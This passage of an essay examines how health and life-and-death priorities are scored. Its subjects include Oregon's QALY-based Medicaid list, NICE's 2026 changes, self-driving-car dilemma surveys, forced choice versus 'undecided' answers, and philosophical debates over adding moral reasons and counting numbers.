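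All the commissioners found the list unacceptable. DiPrete and Coffman, in *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon*, recall that treatment for crooked teeth caused by thumb-sucking ranked above moderately effective treatments for very serious conditions. Dental caps ranked about the same as surgery for appendicitis and ectopic pregnancy, both of which can be fatal.

The formula easily produces such results. Suppose a $40 dental cap improves quality of life by 0.08 for four years, and a $6,000 appendix operation improves it by 0.96 for 50 years. Both cost $125 per QALY. The operation does 150 times as much good as one cap, but it also costs 150 times as much, so the formula treats 150 caps and one operation as equal. Philosophers have gone much further into the question of whether many small benefits can add up to the value of saving a life.

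Some critics blamed the list's problems on errors in the data, but the physician David Hadorn argued that better data would not have helped, because people want to rescue those in danger of dying even when the money would produce more QALYs elsewhere. DiPrete and Coffman, who both worked on the Oregon plan, likewise conclude that the formula could measure the cost of remedying a condition but not the importance of treating it.

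However, the ranking was less absurd than it looked if its only purpose was to get the most QALYs from a budget. On such a list, a cheap treatment can belong above an expensive one without being more important, and if the budget covers both, their order makes no difference. The ranking becomes alarming when the money runs out between them and the state pays for the caps but not the operation.

### Seventeen categories and a lot of rearranging

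The commission responded by sorting care into 17 broad categories and ranking the categories first. According to the Oregon Health Services Commission's *Prioritization of Health Services* (1991), each commissioner weighted three attributes: value to society, value to a person who needs the service, and whether a basic health package must include it. The commissioners then scored every category from 1 to 10 on each attribute. Staff multiplied the scores by the weights, added the products and averaged the totals across commissioners.

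The top category was treatment that prevents death from an acute illness and leads to full recovery, such as an appendix operation. Maternity care came second, and treatment that brings little or no improvement came last. The commission ranked treatments lexicographically, first by category and then, within each category, by net benefit without regard to cost.

The commissioners then went through the list line by line and moved whatever still looked wrong. Staff thought the commissioners had moved about a quarter of the 709 pairs, but OTA found that 53% had moved at least 25 places and 24% at least 100. Sixty pairs crossed the line at 587, below which Oregon would not pay. The commissioners' judgments largely determined the final ranking, and net benefit had little effect on it.

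### Why the federal government refused

Oregon needed federal permission to spend Medicaid money this way, and the Department of Health and Human Services rejected the plan on August 3, 1992. In an analysis that Terdal reproduces, the department said the list rested in substantial part on the premise that a disabled person's life is worth less than a non-disabled person's. This conflicted with the Americans with Disabilities Act, parts of which had taken effect a few days earlier.

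The department objected mainly to the telephone survey. Studies had found that people without a disability consistently underrate the quality of life of those who have it. The commission had also reported that people who had experienced a health problem rated it as less severe than others did. Oregon's lawyers replied that the survey had only a limited effect. But Oregon's own analysis showed that replacing all the survey's values with 0.5 would move more than 120 treatments by at least 30 places, and one by 161.

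The department also objected that the commissioners had used "ability to function" as a guide when they changed the list by hand. It questioned why the plan covered liver transplants for cirrhosis, at line 366, but not for cirrhosis caused by alcohol, at line 690. It could find no medical reason for the difference, and it treated alcoholism as a disability. It suggested that Oregon could instead do as Medicare did and require evidence that these patients had enough support to get through rehabilitation.

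Oregon removed the survey data, won federal approval in March 1993, and began covering people under the plan in February 1994. DiPrete and Coffman say the federal government would accept only two factors, whether a treatment prevents death and what it costs, so the commissioners had to rely more on their own judgment. They add that many of the public's values still influenced the list through that judgment. If so, removing the data in response to a complaint about bias made those values harder to see and challenge.

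The commission later returned to a formula. The method it completed in 2006, in use since 2008 according to the Oregon Health Authority's *Prioritization Methodology* (2013), combines adding and multiplying:

score = category weight × (sum of impact ratings) × effectiveness × need

The impact ratings cover healthy years lost, suffering, effects on other people, the vulnerability of those affected and, for some categories, whether early treatment prevents complications. Effectiveness runs from 0 to 5, and need is the share of cases that require medical care. A fully effective cure for a fatal disease, with a category weight of 40, impact ratings that add up to 12 and a need of 1, scores 40 × 12 × 5 × 1 = 2,400. Because the factors are multiplied, a treatment that does not work scores zero however terrible the disease, which adding them would not guarantee. Maternity care has a category weight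 of 100, so a maternity service with the same effectiveness and need scores 2,500 with impact ratings that add up to only 5.

The argument about disability has continued in Oregon. In February 2024, Terdal thanked a state House committee for supporting a bill to ban QALYs from the list.

### Health gains and the people who receive them

The objection holds even if the survey is unbiased. Suppose two people will die without treatment and would live another 20 years with it. One would be in full health, and the other is the wheelchair user with a value of 0.613. Saving the first adds 20 QALYs and saving the second adds 12.3. If a health service pays up to £35,000 per QALY, it could spend £700,000 on a medicine for the first person but only about £429,000 on one for the second.

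Defenders reply that QALYs measure the value of health gains, not of people. An extra year at the same quality counts equally for rich and poor, and relieving slight pain adds 0.063 QALYs a year whether or not the patient can walk. People in poor health have more to gain from a cure. If a health service gave disability no weight, it would have no reason to pay for treating it.

Scoring treatments by the gain in health-state value works well for those that improve health, but not for those that save lives. When a treatment saves a wheelchair user's life without changing the disability, the scored gain depends on the disability, even though the person stands to lose everything they have, just as a patient without the disability does. In practice, health services mostly evaluate medicines for large groups, so the objection matters most when a disease comes with a lasting disability or mainly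 affects disabled people.

Using disabled people's own ratings would reduce the problem but create another. Suppose wheelchair users rate this state at 0.85:

| QALYs over 20 years | Public's value, 0.613 | Wheelchair users' value, 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Saving a wheelchair user's life | 12.3 | 17 |
| Restoring a wheelchair user to full health | 7.7 | 3 |

The two rows always add up to 20. The higher a value set rates life with a disability, the less value it gives to treatments that remove the disability. Choosing different respondents can't avoid this trade-off as long as one number determines both the value of living with the disability and the value of removing it.

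### Two repairs

One proposal is to count every year of added life equally, whatever the patient's health, and to keep the usual values for improvements in quality of life. Saving either patient then counts as 20.

This method ignores how well people live during the added years. Suppose one drug adds ten years at a quality of 0.5, and another adds ten years at 0.9. Both count as 10, although every patient would prefer the second. The method can also give different totals for the same result. If patients already take the first drug and a new pill raises their quality of life from 0.5 to 0.9, the pill adds 4, for a total of 14. A single drug with the same combined effect would count as 10. Reporting this figure alongside ordinary QALYs would at least show decision-makers when the two measures give different results.

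The other proposal is to give extra weight to health gains for people with severe conditions. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which decides whether the National Health Service in England should fund new medicines, already does this. It multiplies QALYs by 1.2 or 1.7 when patients would otherwise lose a large part of their expected future health.

Severity weights help people whose illness leaves them badly off, but they widen the gap between the two patients. Both would die without treatment, so both would qualify for the highest weight. Saving the first would then count as 34 QALYs and saving the wheelchair user as 20.8.

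### What NICE changed in 2026

NICE has recently changed how much it will pay for a QALY and how it calculates one. NICE's *Annual report and accounts 25 to 26* says the government announced higher cost limits in December 2025 and that NICE's committees would apply them from April 2026. According to NICE, the limits are now £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY.

On August 27, 2026, NICE confirmed that it would replace its value set for the older three-level questionnaire with one for the five-level version. It is using a new set for the whole United Kingdom rather than Devlin and colleagues' set for England. *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and Nathan, 2026) describes 1,200 time trade-off interviews, which covered 102 states, and the model used to estimate values for the rest. Anxiety or depression and usual activities affect the values more than in the old set, while the worst state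 has a similar value.

The new numbers will change which medicines look worth buying. Lamb (2026), in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, reports that treatments that extend life now tend to look more cost-effective, and treatments that only improve its quality tend to look less so. He writes for the trade association of British drug companies, which have money at stake, but NICE cites similar results. In NICE's analysis, the cost per QALY rose by an average of 59% for medicines that did not affect length of life. A rise of that size would take a medicine from £25,000 per QALY, the bottom of NICE's range, to £39,750, which is above the top.

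This is the trade-off from the wheelchair example on a national scale. If the new set gives higher values to most states of poor health, living longer in them counts for more and getting out of them counts for less. Disabled people could therefore gain when a medicine would save their lives but lose when it would relieve their symptoms.

NICE accepts in its equality assessment that new treatments for several conditions might become less cost-effective. It said in its consultation that it would offset any harm by promoting the flexibility its methods already allow. It also proposed to use the new values only in evaluations that begin after it updates its manuals, so for a while NICE could evaluate two similar medicines with different value sets, depending on when each evaluation began.

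## Equal treatment and the refusal to choose

In the time trade-off interviews used to set health-state values, respondents adjust a number of years until they have no preference between two lives. Most pairwise comparisons don't let respondents say that two options are equally good. A Moral Machine visitor who thought a man and a woman had the same claim to be saved still had to pick one of them.

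### Adding a third answer

In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) asked people what policy self-driving cars should follow, with one question for each of eight attributes. For age, participants could say the car should save children, save elderly people, or treat both equally. Equal treatment was the most popular answer to every question except the one about saving many people or few. Bigman and Gray conclude that people's apparent wish to treat lives unequally comes from the Moral Machine site's forced choices.

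Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) point out in their *Reply to* Bigman and Gray that the two surveys used different methods. The Moral Machine varied nine attributes together, which takes far more answers than most surveys can collect, while Bigman and Gray asked one general question about each attribute. The difference matters because someone who favours equality in eight separate answers has not said what to do when saving one child means killing two elders. But it doesn't fully explain why equal treatment was so popular.

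Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) report in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* that 77.3% of participants in Bigman and Gray's first study and 61.1% in their second chose equal treatment for age. These figures are hard to reconcile with the Moral Machine's if people who want equality choose at random when forced. Suppose 61.1% of the site's visitors had chosen at random and the rest had always spared the young. The younger group would have survived in 38.9% + 30.55%, or about 69%, of the age dilemmas. With the first study's figure, it would have survived in about 61%, but the real share was about 74.5%. Either the site's visitors favoured the young more than Bigman and Gray's participants did, or many people who say they want equality lean towards the young when they have to choose.

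### What equality tells a car to do

An instruction to treat people equally does not settle whether a car should swerve, so Paulo and his co-authors prefer the term impartiality, which they take from the philosopher Bernard Gert. A choice is impartial with respect to gender if gender has no influence on it. In an additive score, this means giving gender a weight of zero. If the options differ only in gender, they tie, and the car needs a tie-breaking rule.

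Suppose the car is heading for a woman and can swerve into a man. It could toss a coin, stay on course, or alternate, killing the woman in this accident and the man in the next one like it. All three rules ignore gender, but a coin toss gives the woman an even chance of surviving, while staying on course gives her none.

Some cases need two rules. Suppose the car will kill a mother and her child if it stays on course, only the child if it swerves left, and only the mother if it swerves right. If the car always stays on course, both die every time, and if it chooses at random among the three options, both die a third of the time. The sensible rule is to save as many lives as possible first, and then choose at random between left and right.

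Paulo and colleagues gave 102 people nine dilemmas each, with an impartial option that was either inaction, a random choice or alternation. Participants chose the impartial option 68% of the time overall: 76% when it was inaction, 67% when it was a random choice and 61% when it was alternation. Their answers varied more with who was in danger. They chose the impartial option 90% of the time for a man and a woman, 74% for a doctor and a homeless person, and 41% for a child and an elderly person. In the remaining age dilemmas, they saved the child.

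Support for equal treatment by age was much lower than in Bigman and Gray's studies. Paulo and colleagues suggest that the wording may explain this. It's easier to endorse treating people "equally" than to endorse a coin toss that might kill a child. The popularity of inaction suggests that participants wanted more than impartiality. Some probably disliked the idea of a car steering into anyone.

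A government can also require impartiality whatever the public prefers. The German ethics commission's 2017 rule does this by forbidding distinctions between victims based on personal features. Awad and colleagues noted in their original article that the commission put human life above animal life but left open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many. The rule matches the views of most of Paulo and colleagues' participants on gender but conflicts with the views of most of them on age. It also doesn't determine what the car should do when one person is in front of it and one is to the side.

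### Equal when people set the numbers

To test whether people who call two groups equal choose between them at random, researchers have to ask the same people both to compare the groups' value and to choose one. In *Moral preferences in helping dilemmas expressed by matching and forced choice*, Erlandsson, Lindkvist and colleagues (2020) did this with imaginary medical projects. Participants first filled in a missing number to make two projects equally attractive, for example how many men one project must treat to be as good as another that treats 100 women. Later they had to choose between the same two projects, with their own number filled in.

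A participant who has made two projects exactly equal should have no preference between them. The researchers told participants to choose randomly when this happened, and in the second of their two studies they gave them a random number generator. The table shows the results of the second study, which included 435 Americans. The last column covers people who had valued the first group more highly, so choosing that group meant treating fewer patients.

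| First group or second group | Set equal numbers | Of these, chose the first group | Valued the first group more, and chose it although it was smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women or men | 94.9% | 82.4% | Too few people to tell |
| Americans or Germans | 81.4% | 89.7% | 73.1% |
| Children or adults | 56.8% | 88.0% | 82.8% |
| Runners and dieters or smokers and drinkers | 46.2% | 83.3% | 73.5% |
| Treatment without side effects or with a small risk of a deadly one | 25.8% | 97.2% | 59.3% |
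| Existing or future patients | 14.9% | 98.2% | 82.2% |

Nearly everyone said that 100 women and 100 men were equally worth treating, but more than four fifths of them then chose the women. The numbers they set imply a weight of zero for gender, while a logit model fitted to their choices would give being female a part-worth of about 1.5. Ordinary indecision can't explain this, because it would lead about as many people to choose the men as the women.

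The last column shows how people chose between two groups they had rated as equally good to treat. Suppose someone writes that treating 150 adults is as good as treating 100 children, which makes a child worth 1.5 adults. Offered exactly that choice, most such people took the 100 children, as if a child were worth more than 1.5 adults. An earlier study of Swedish students found much the same, although they made their choices at least a month after setting the numbers.

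Psychologists call this the prominence effect, the tendency to give the more important attribute more weight when choosing than when matching. One of two causes Erlandsson and colleagues suggest is that the 100 printed on the form acts as an anchor. A person who would really need 200 adults to balance 100 children may start from 100, adjust upwards and stop too soon at 150. Choosing the 100 children over 150 adults then fits that person's real view.

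The other suggested cause is that people want an answer they can defend. Few would want to write that a woman's life is worth more than a man's, and they can avoid doing so by giving both the same number. When they have to choose one, they can no longer treat the two equally, and helping women may then seem easier to justify than helping men.

More charitably, the people who set equal numbers may put the number of lives first and use gender only to break a tie, which is a lexicographic rule. They would then switch to the men if the choice were between 100 women and 101 men. Too few people valued women more highly in the matching task for the study to test this. The rule also can't explain why people chose 100 children over the larger number of adults they had called equally good.

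Some participants probably misunderstood the matching task. Of the 67 people whose numbers implied that adults mattered more than children, 66 then chose the children. Anyone who wanted to favour children had to write a larger number for the adults, which is easy to get backwards. Such mistakes make the matching weights for age less reliable, but they can hardly explain why almost everyone wrote 100 for both women and men.

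Neither method is obviously right for a hospital. The forced choices better predict what people will do when they must pick between equal groups. But a hospital that turns those choices into a gender weight could treat 100 women instead of 110 men, a trade most of these participants rejected when they set the numbers.

### Fairness that no single choice reveals

All these questions concern one case at a time. Flanigan and Si (2026) argue in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* that some moral demands apply to a whole rule, and that answers about single cases can miss them completely. Their simplest example has two recipients and two goods, and it also works with two towns and two kidneys.

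Suppose one kidney arrives on Monday and another on Tuesday. Each day the hospital must choose between a patient from North and a patient from South, who are otherwise alike. The last column shows twice the share of kidneys that goes to the town with fewer, so 1 means an even split.

| Rule | Monday | Tuesday | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | North | North | 0 |
| 2 | North | South | 1 |
| 3 | South | North | 1 |
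| 4 | South | South | 0 |

Rules 1 and 2 make the same choice on Monday. They differ on Tuesday, but choosing either of two similar patients isn't unfair in itself. Rule 1 is unfair only because North gets both kidneys.

Someone who cares about fairness and is asked who should get Monday's kidney will choose whichever of North and South won't get Tuesday's. If they know nothing about Tuesday, they have equally strong reasons to choose either, so we can't tell from their answer how much fairness matters to them.

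Suppose this respondent gives fairness a weight of 0.9 and the interests of relatives in North a weight of 0.1. Fairness cancels out in each question, so the respondent leans towards North both times. An analyst would conclude that the respondent cares only about the relatives, and would recommend Rule 1. But by the respondent's own weights, Rule 1 scores 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, while Rule 2 scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. Flanigan and Si prove that when a demand cancels out like this in every question, no analysis of single-case comparisons can recover its weight, however many answers people give.

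A respondent who wants proportionality can also give answers that misrepresent that wish. Suppose North and South are to share two kidneys, one available on Monday and one on Tuesday, and a respondent wants North to get 55% of the kidneys because 55% of the patients live there. If the error is the sum of the squared gaps between each town's actual and ideal share, splitting the kidneys gives an error of 0.005, giving both to North 0.405, and giving both to South 0.605. Choosing North on Monday therefore reduces the error by 0.6 if South gets Tuesday's kidney, while choosing South on Monday reduces it by only 0.4 if North gets Tuesday's. A respondent who averages these two possibilities will favour North on Monday and, by the same reasoning, on Tuesday. If the analyst treats each answer as a preference for North, North gets both kidneys, although the respondent wanted it to have 55%.

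These results depend on how respondents imagine the cases they aren't asked about. A real person might assume that South has been neglected and answer accordingly. Researchers could remove the guesswork by including each town's recent share of kidneys in the question. They could also ask about whole policies, as the heart-transplant survey did when it listed the transplant rate in disadvantaged communities. Fairness can then have a weight in an additive score like any other attribute, so the problem in this example comes from asking about cases in isolation, not from adding up weights.

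### Being torn is different from a tie

Flanigan and Si also object that people may have no preference to report. They may be indifferent, with little reason to choose either option, or conflicted, with strong reasons for both, as when someone has to choose between saving their mother and saving 1,000 strangers.

An additive score can't distinguish these because it keeps only the difference between the two sides. In the committee's example, patient B, the child, leads by 0.2 on age and 0.2 on survival, while patient A leads by 0.3 on dependants, so B leads by 0.1 overall. The lead is also 0.1 between two patients who are alike except that one has a slightly better chance of survival, worth 0.1. The logit model therefore predicts the same 73% for both pairs when k is 10.

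Flanigan and Si also keep the total, which is 0.7 for the first pair and 0.1 for the second. In their model, a respondent is indifferent when the total falls below a threshold, and in conflict when the total is large enough but the lead is less than a set fraction of it. If the threshold and the fraction are both 0.25, the respondent is in conflict over A and B, because the total of 0.7 is above 0.25 and the lead of 0.1 is less than 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.175. The respondent is indifferent between the second pair, because the total of 0.1 is below 0.25.

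Philosophers use the small-improvement argument to show why conflict is not a tie. If two options are equal, making one slightly better must make it the better option. In the committee's table, a child with no dependants and poor survival prospects scores 0.5, and so does an elder with dependants and good prospects. Suppose a respondent can't choose between them, and the child's prospects then improve by an amount worth 0.05. The child now scores 0.55, but the respondent may well still be unable to choose, which would make no sense if the two had been equal before. In Flanigan and Si's model with these thresholds, the conflict ends only when the child's prospects are as good as the elder's.

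Philosophers who accept this argument often conclude that such options are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equal. The example doesn't establish this, because the respondent may be unsure which patient has the stronger claim, and a small improvement needn't remove that doubt. In either case, it would be wrong to treat the answer as a tie.

Forced choices can't distinguish a person who is torn from one who has precise weights but chooses with some noise. With k at 10, the logit model gives the improved child only a 62% chance of being picked, so the second person would also look hesitant. Researchers have to let people say that they are torn. Flanigan and Si went back to the 20 kidney interviews and looked for signs of indecision, such as hedging, going back and forth, or calling the choice difficult. They found at least one sign in 18 interviews, and in 8 they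 found signs on two or more of the three choices. One person, after deciding, said "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

### What an "undecided" answer adds

Flanigan and Si simulated what happens when torn or indifferent people have to answer anyway. They created 40 artificial respondents, each with weights for five attributes, and fitted an ordinary logit model to their answers. An undecided respondent followed one of three rules: toss a coin, go by its most important decisive attribute, or pick the patient most like itself.

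| Habit when undecided | Average loss | Loss in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Go by the most important attribute | 1.1% | 17% |
| Pick the patient most like oneself | 2.6% | 39% |

The average loss is the score given up by following the estimated weights, relative to the typical gap between the best and worst patient. It is small, so following them usually means choosing a patient who scores nearly as high as the best one. But the weights themselves were further off, with errors of 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. Respondents who fell back on their most important attribute raised its estimated weight by 0.13 on average. If the people in Erlandsson and colleagues' study did something similar, a forced-choice survey would exaggerate the importance of the attributes that are easiest to defend.

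In the next simulations, respondents could say that they were undecided. When indecision was fairly common, with both thresholds at 0.4, a program that used these answers brought the combined error of the five weights below 0.05 after about 25 questions. After 100 questions the error was 0.014. With forced answers it was 0.16, even though those respondents followed the logit model perfectly. When the undecided answers were thrown out, the error was 0.34.

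An undecided answer is useful because it shows that the reasons on the two sides are nearly balanced, or that there is little reason either way, while a decisive answer shows only which side is ahead. Asking people whether they were torn or indifferent made almost no difference to the speed of learning. The distinction may still matter for policy, since people who are indifferent will probably accept either outcome, while people who are torn may regret both.

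These results are promising, but they probably show the method at its best. The simulated respondents reported indecision accurately, apart from some noise, and the program chose its questions to take advantage of that. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might click "undecided" to avoid thinking about a hard question. Forcing an answer also worked better than allowing "undecided" in their most extreme setting, where respondents were undecided about nearly everything.

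### When somebody still has to decide

A survey can accept "undecided" as an answer, even though a hospital or a car can't avoid the choice. If the hospital gives a kidney to neither of two patients, both lose, and a car that does nothing still hits whoever is in front of it. A forced question resembles those situations more closely, but the respondent isn't the one who has to act. If half the public is torn between two kinds of patient, the hospital can learn this from a survey that allows "undecided" and then choose a fair procedure for those cases. If the survey forces an answer, the hospital may mistake a narrow, reluctant majority for a public preference.

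An "undecided" option needs careful wording. Erlandsson and colleagues note that "prefer not to choose" could mean that neither project goes ahead, or that somebody else makes the choice. Respondents who fear that neither will go ahead will choose a patient, but they may not if they assume somebody else will decide. Researchers should therefore state what happens when a respondent doesn't choose, for example that a coin toss will settle it.

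Lotteries suit cases where people see no decisive reason either way, though the philosopher John Taurek would toss a coin even when one group is larger. Erlandsson and colleagues cite research in which people considered coin tosses fair but inappropriate for decisions about life and death, although Paulo and colleagues' participants accepted a random choice two thirds of the time. A lottery that gives two towns equal chances can still give them unequal shares. Tossing a coin for each of the two kidneys sends both to the same town half the time. Over 100 kidneys, each town would usually get between 40 and 60. Alternation guarantees an even split, but it was the least popular of Paulo and colleagues' three rules.

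Fixed constraints work better when a society has already decided that something must not count. The German rule removes personal features before scoring, and a hospital could also constrain its whole allocation rule, for example by guaranteeing each town a minimum share of kidneys. But a ban is easy to weaken by accident, such as by leaving age out of a score while counting years of life gained. Constraints also leave many cases undecided, so the hospital still needs a score or a lottery to decide them.

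Flanigan and Si propose asking people for their priorities directly. Respondents would first describe in words how the rule should and shouldn't behave. The researchers would then turn each priority into a formula and use comparisons to estimate its weight. They would also ask for reasons along the way to find priorities that people had forgotten to mention. This could recover some demands that an ordinary analysis of single cases gets wrong. To detect demands that cancel out completely, such as fairness between the two towns, the researchers would also need to ask about whole rules.

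Flanigan and Si have not tested this with real people, and what people say could be translated into the wrong formula. "Give each town its fair share" might mean a share based on the town's population, its number of patients or how ill they are, and the respondent may not have decided which. People may also state the priorities they think they ought to have. Most of Erlandsson and colleagues' participants would presumably have listed equal treatment of men and women as a priority, and then chosen the women. Researchers could show people that mismatch and ask whether they want the hospital to follow their stated priority or their choice.

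## Thought experiments against adding

Many survey respondents state one priority but follow another when they choose, so their answers can't settle whether adding is the right way to combine moral reasons. Philosophers have tested adding with invented cases. Some test adding up the attributes of one person or act, and others test adding across the people in a group.

### Two cousins in a bath

In 1975 the philosopher James Rachels described two men who each want a young cousin dead. Smith drowns the boy in the bath. Jones arrives planning to do the same, finds his cousin already unconscious under the water, and lets him drown. The cases differ only in that Smith kills his cousin and Jones lets his die. Rachels thought Smith behaved no worse than Jones, and concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting someone die.

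In *The additive fallacy*, Kagan (1988) objects to this kind of reasoning, which he calls a contrast argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, he thinks it assumes that a factor that matters at all must make a difference in every pair of cases that are otherwise alike. That in turn assumes that an act's moral status is a sum of separate contributions. If killing subtracts k from an act's score, Smith's act is k worse than Jones's, and the gap is also k in every other matched pair. So if the two acts in the bathroom are equally bad, k is zero, and killing is no worse than letting die in any matched pair.

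Kagan's counterexample is self-defence. Suppose an attacker is trying to push you off a cliff, and you will survive only if he falls. Most people would say you may push him, and may also leave him hanging if he slips. Now suppose you are instead with an innocent stranger on a ledge that can't hold you both much longer. If the stranger slips, you needn't pull them back, but you may not push them off. The difference between killing and letting die seems to matter a great deal with the stranger but not at all with the attacker.

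However, judgements about what is permissible are not enough to refute adding. Suppose an act is wrong if it scores below 0, killing subtracts 3, and being under attack adds 10. Pushing the attacker scores 7 and leaving him to fall scores 10, so both are permissible. Pushing the stranger scores −3 and leaving the stranger to fall scores 0, so only pushing is wrong. Adding therefore gives all four expected verdicts. The counterexample works only if killing the attacker is no worse than letting him fall, and people may be less sure of that than of the four verdicts.

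Kagan also asks why anyone should add the factors instead of multiplying them. With multiplication, self-defence could reduce the wrong of killing to zero, while killing in other cases would keep its full weight.

Scott Hill offers other matched pairs in which, unlike in Rachels's, killing does seem worse than letting die. He argues that at least one of the two sets of intuitions must be mistaken, but on Kagan's view each could be right about its own cases. A defender of adding might reply that Smith and Jones are both so wicked that we overlook a real difference between them. But then the bathroom case doesn't show that k is zero, so Rachels's argument still fails.

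The same problem affects surveys that vary one attribute at a time. If respondents are indifferent between a man and a woman who are otherwise alike, gender has no weight in that pair. Gender could still have weight in other pairs if it interacts with another attribute, and such surveys cannot detect interactions.

### Happiness for the virtuous and the vicious

In 1903 the philosopher G. E. Moore called a whole an "organic unity" if its value differs from the sum of the values of its parts. *The Significance of Value Additivity* (Brown, 2020) gives the example of a football team whose mediocre players work well together and beat a team of brilliant individualists.

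According to Frances Kamm's related principle of contextual interaction, a moral factor may have one effect in one context and a different effect, or none, in another. Kamm allows the role of the factor itself to change, whereas Moore held that the parts keep their own value wherever they appear and that combining them adds or removes value.

Her principle makes it hard to use a judgement about one case to correct a judgement about another, because we can always attribute a clash between them to context. Norcross (2008) discusses how much weight Kamm's method gives to judgements about cases, which matters most when those judgements are hard to correct.

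Brown works through an example that Graham Oddie based on Kant's ethics. It is better for a virtuous person to be happy than unhappy, but better for a vicious person to be unhappy. These values fit that view:

| | Happy | Unhappy |
|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | 6 | 4 |
| Vicious | 0 | 2 |

Happiness raises the value for one person and lowers it for the other, which no additive score can reproduce. Researchers also found interactions in the Moral Machine data.

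### Adding enough terms

The usual defence of adding is to add more. Let G be 1 for a virtuous person and 0 for a vicious one, and let H be 1 for a happy person and 0 for an unhappy one. Then:

value = 2 + 2G − 2H + 4GH

The last term, an interaction, counts only when the person is both virtuous and happy. The formula gives 6, 4, 0 and 2, as in the table. The same method works for any finite set of profiles, because the scorer can add terms for combinations of categories until every profile has the right value. The hospital committee's 12 profiles would need at most 11 terms besides the constant, compared with 4 part-worths in the original score.

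Brown proves a general result of this kind differently. Each part in his proof is a statement that rules out one profile. In the example, "not both virtuous and happy" gets −2, "not both virtuous and unhappy" gets 0, "not both vicious and unhappy" gets 2, and "not both vicious and happy" gets 4. The last three statements are true of a virtuous and happy person, whose total is therefore 0 + 2 + 4 = 6. The totals for the other three profiles are also correct.

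So any values can be written as a sum. But the numbers in the sum no longer show what each attribute contributes by itself. In the formula above, happiness has a weight of −2, although it is good for the virtuous. The weight depends on which profile the scorer treats as the starting point:

| Starting point | Constant | Weight of happiness | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicious and unhappy | 2 | −2 | +4 if virtuous and happy |
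| Virtuous and unhappy | 4 | +2 | −4 if vicious and happy |
| Average of all four | 3 | 0 | +1 if happiness matches virtue, −1 if not |

All three versions give the same four values, so it makes no sense to ask whether happiness is "really" worth −2, 2 or 0, or to ask what it contributes without saying to whom. The arithmetic is also consistent with both Moore and Kamm, because the interaction of 4 could be the extra value of a combination or the change in the weight of happiness from −2 to 2.

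If an analyst leaves out the interaction between character and happiness, the weight on happiness depends on the mix of profiles in the survey. Suppose character and happiness vary independently across the profiles. If 80% of the profiles are virtuous, a simple sum fitted to the values would give happiness a weight of 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2. If 20% are virtuous, the weight would be −1.2.

Brown considers the objection that working backwards from the totals is cheating, because the value of the parts is supposed to explain the value of the whole. He replies that he defends only the claim that the numbers add up, and he finds the explanatory claim very implausible. In his view, the value of a part matters in practice only if the part can exist alone. Nobody is happy without also being virtuous, vicious or something in between, so only the values of whole profiles matter.

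This is a good defence of the formula, but it gives up the clear statement of how much each factor counts that many people want from a weighted score. If a hospital publishes a weight of 0.5 for age but the score needs large interactions to work, patients learn little from that weight without the rest of the formula. Like the whole-profile scores for kidney patients, a model with a term for every combination also can't predict anything about a profile that nobody has judged.

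### Choosing better attributes

Sometimes a scorer can avoid the interaction by choosing different attributes. Oddie replaces happiness with getting what one deserves, which is happiness for the virtuous and unhappiness for the vicious. Virtue is then worth 4 and getting what one deserves is worth 2. Both weights now have a clear meaning, and adding them gives the original values of 6, 4, 2 and 0.

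In *Is value additive?*, Schwarz defends a general version of this idea. He thinks a thing's goodness is always the sum of the goodness of its features, provided we start from the features that matter in themselves. In the cliff case, the feature that matters might be violating someone's rights. Pushing the stranger violates a right, but pushing the attacker doesn't, and neither does leaving either of them to fall. If so, Kagan is right that killing doesn't always make the same difference, but we may still be able to add the underlying reasons.

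Choosing better attributes won't always remove the need for an interaction. Someone might value virtue and happiness only when they occur together, and regard the other three cases as equally bad. Oddie shows that no pair of independent yes-or-no attributes can express those values as a simple sum. People might also invent an attribute afterwards to fit a verdict they already held.

### Six people and one drug

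A rescuer can save one person alone, and this difference between people and attributes matters for Brown's defence. It lets us ask what saving that person is worth, and whether saving five is worth five times as much.

Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, imagines that he has the only supply of a drug that six people need to survive. One needs all of it, and the other five need a fifth each. Most people would save the five. Taurek denies that he has a duty to save them just because there are more of them. If all six were strangers, he would toss a coin, which gives everyone a 50% chance. He would do the same if there were fifty people on one side.

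Taurek's first argument is about David, who needs the whole supply. If the drug belongs to David, he may take it himself, and the five can't demand that he die for them. Taurek argues that if David may value his own life above theirs, a friend of David's who owns the drug may do so too. If the deaths of the five were worse than David's, and this created a duty to prevent them, the owner's liking for David could hardly cancel that duty, just as it would not cancel a contract to supply the five.

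Taurek's second argument compares saving people with saving objects. He would save five valuable objects from a fire rather than one, because each has a value to him and the values add up. With people, he cares about what each person stands to lose. None of the five loses more because four others die as well, and nobody suffers a loss five times as great as David's. Similarly, minor headaches in many different people don't add up to anyone having a migraine.

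### Why more might count for more

Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, examines a version of the first argument in which we could save either the life of one stranger, X, or the arm of another, Y. Taurek thinks that Y may save his own arm. He also thinks that we ought to do whatever Y ought to do, so we have no duty to save X's life. The second step is the weak one, because morality may allow people to give special weight to their own bodies without allowing an uninvolved rescuer to give those bodies the same weight. If so, David's right to keep his drug is little evidence of what an impartial stranger should do with it.

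The second argument is harder to dismiss because nobody does suffer five deaths. But *Counting the Numbers Fairly* (2012) points out that the additional people's losses should still count for something, even if they don't make anyone else's loss greater. Parfit answers that equal concern is why numbers matter. If each person's life gets the same positive weight, saving two lives gets more weight than saving one.

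Kamm and T. M. Scanlon try to justify saving the larger group without adding. Doggett sets out their reasoning in *What Is Wrong with Kamm and Scanlon’s Arguments Against Taurek*. With one person on each side, a coin toss is fair. If a second person joins one side and the rescuer still tosses a coin, the newcomer can complain that the rescuer is deciding as if that person were not there. To give the newcomer's life some weight, the rescuer has to let it break the tie.

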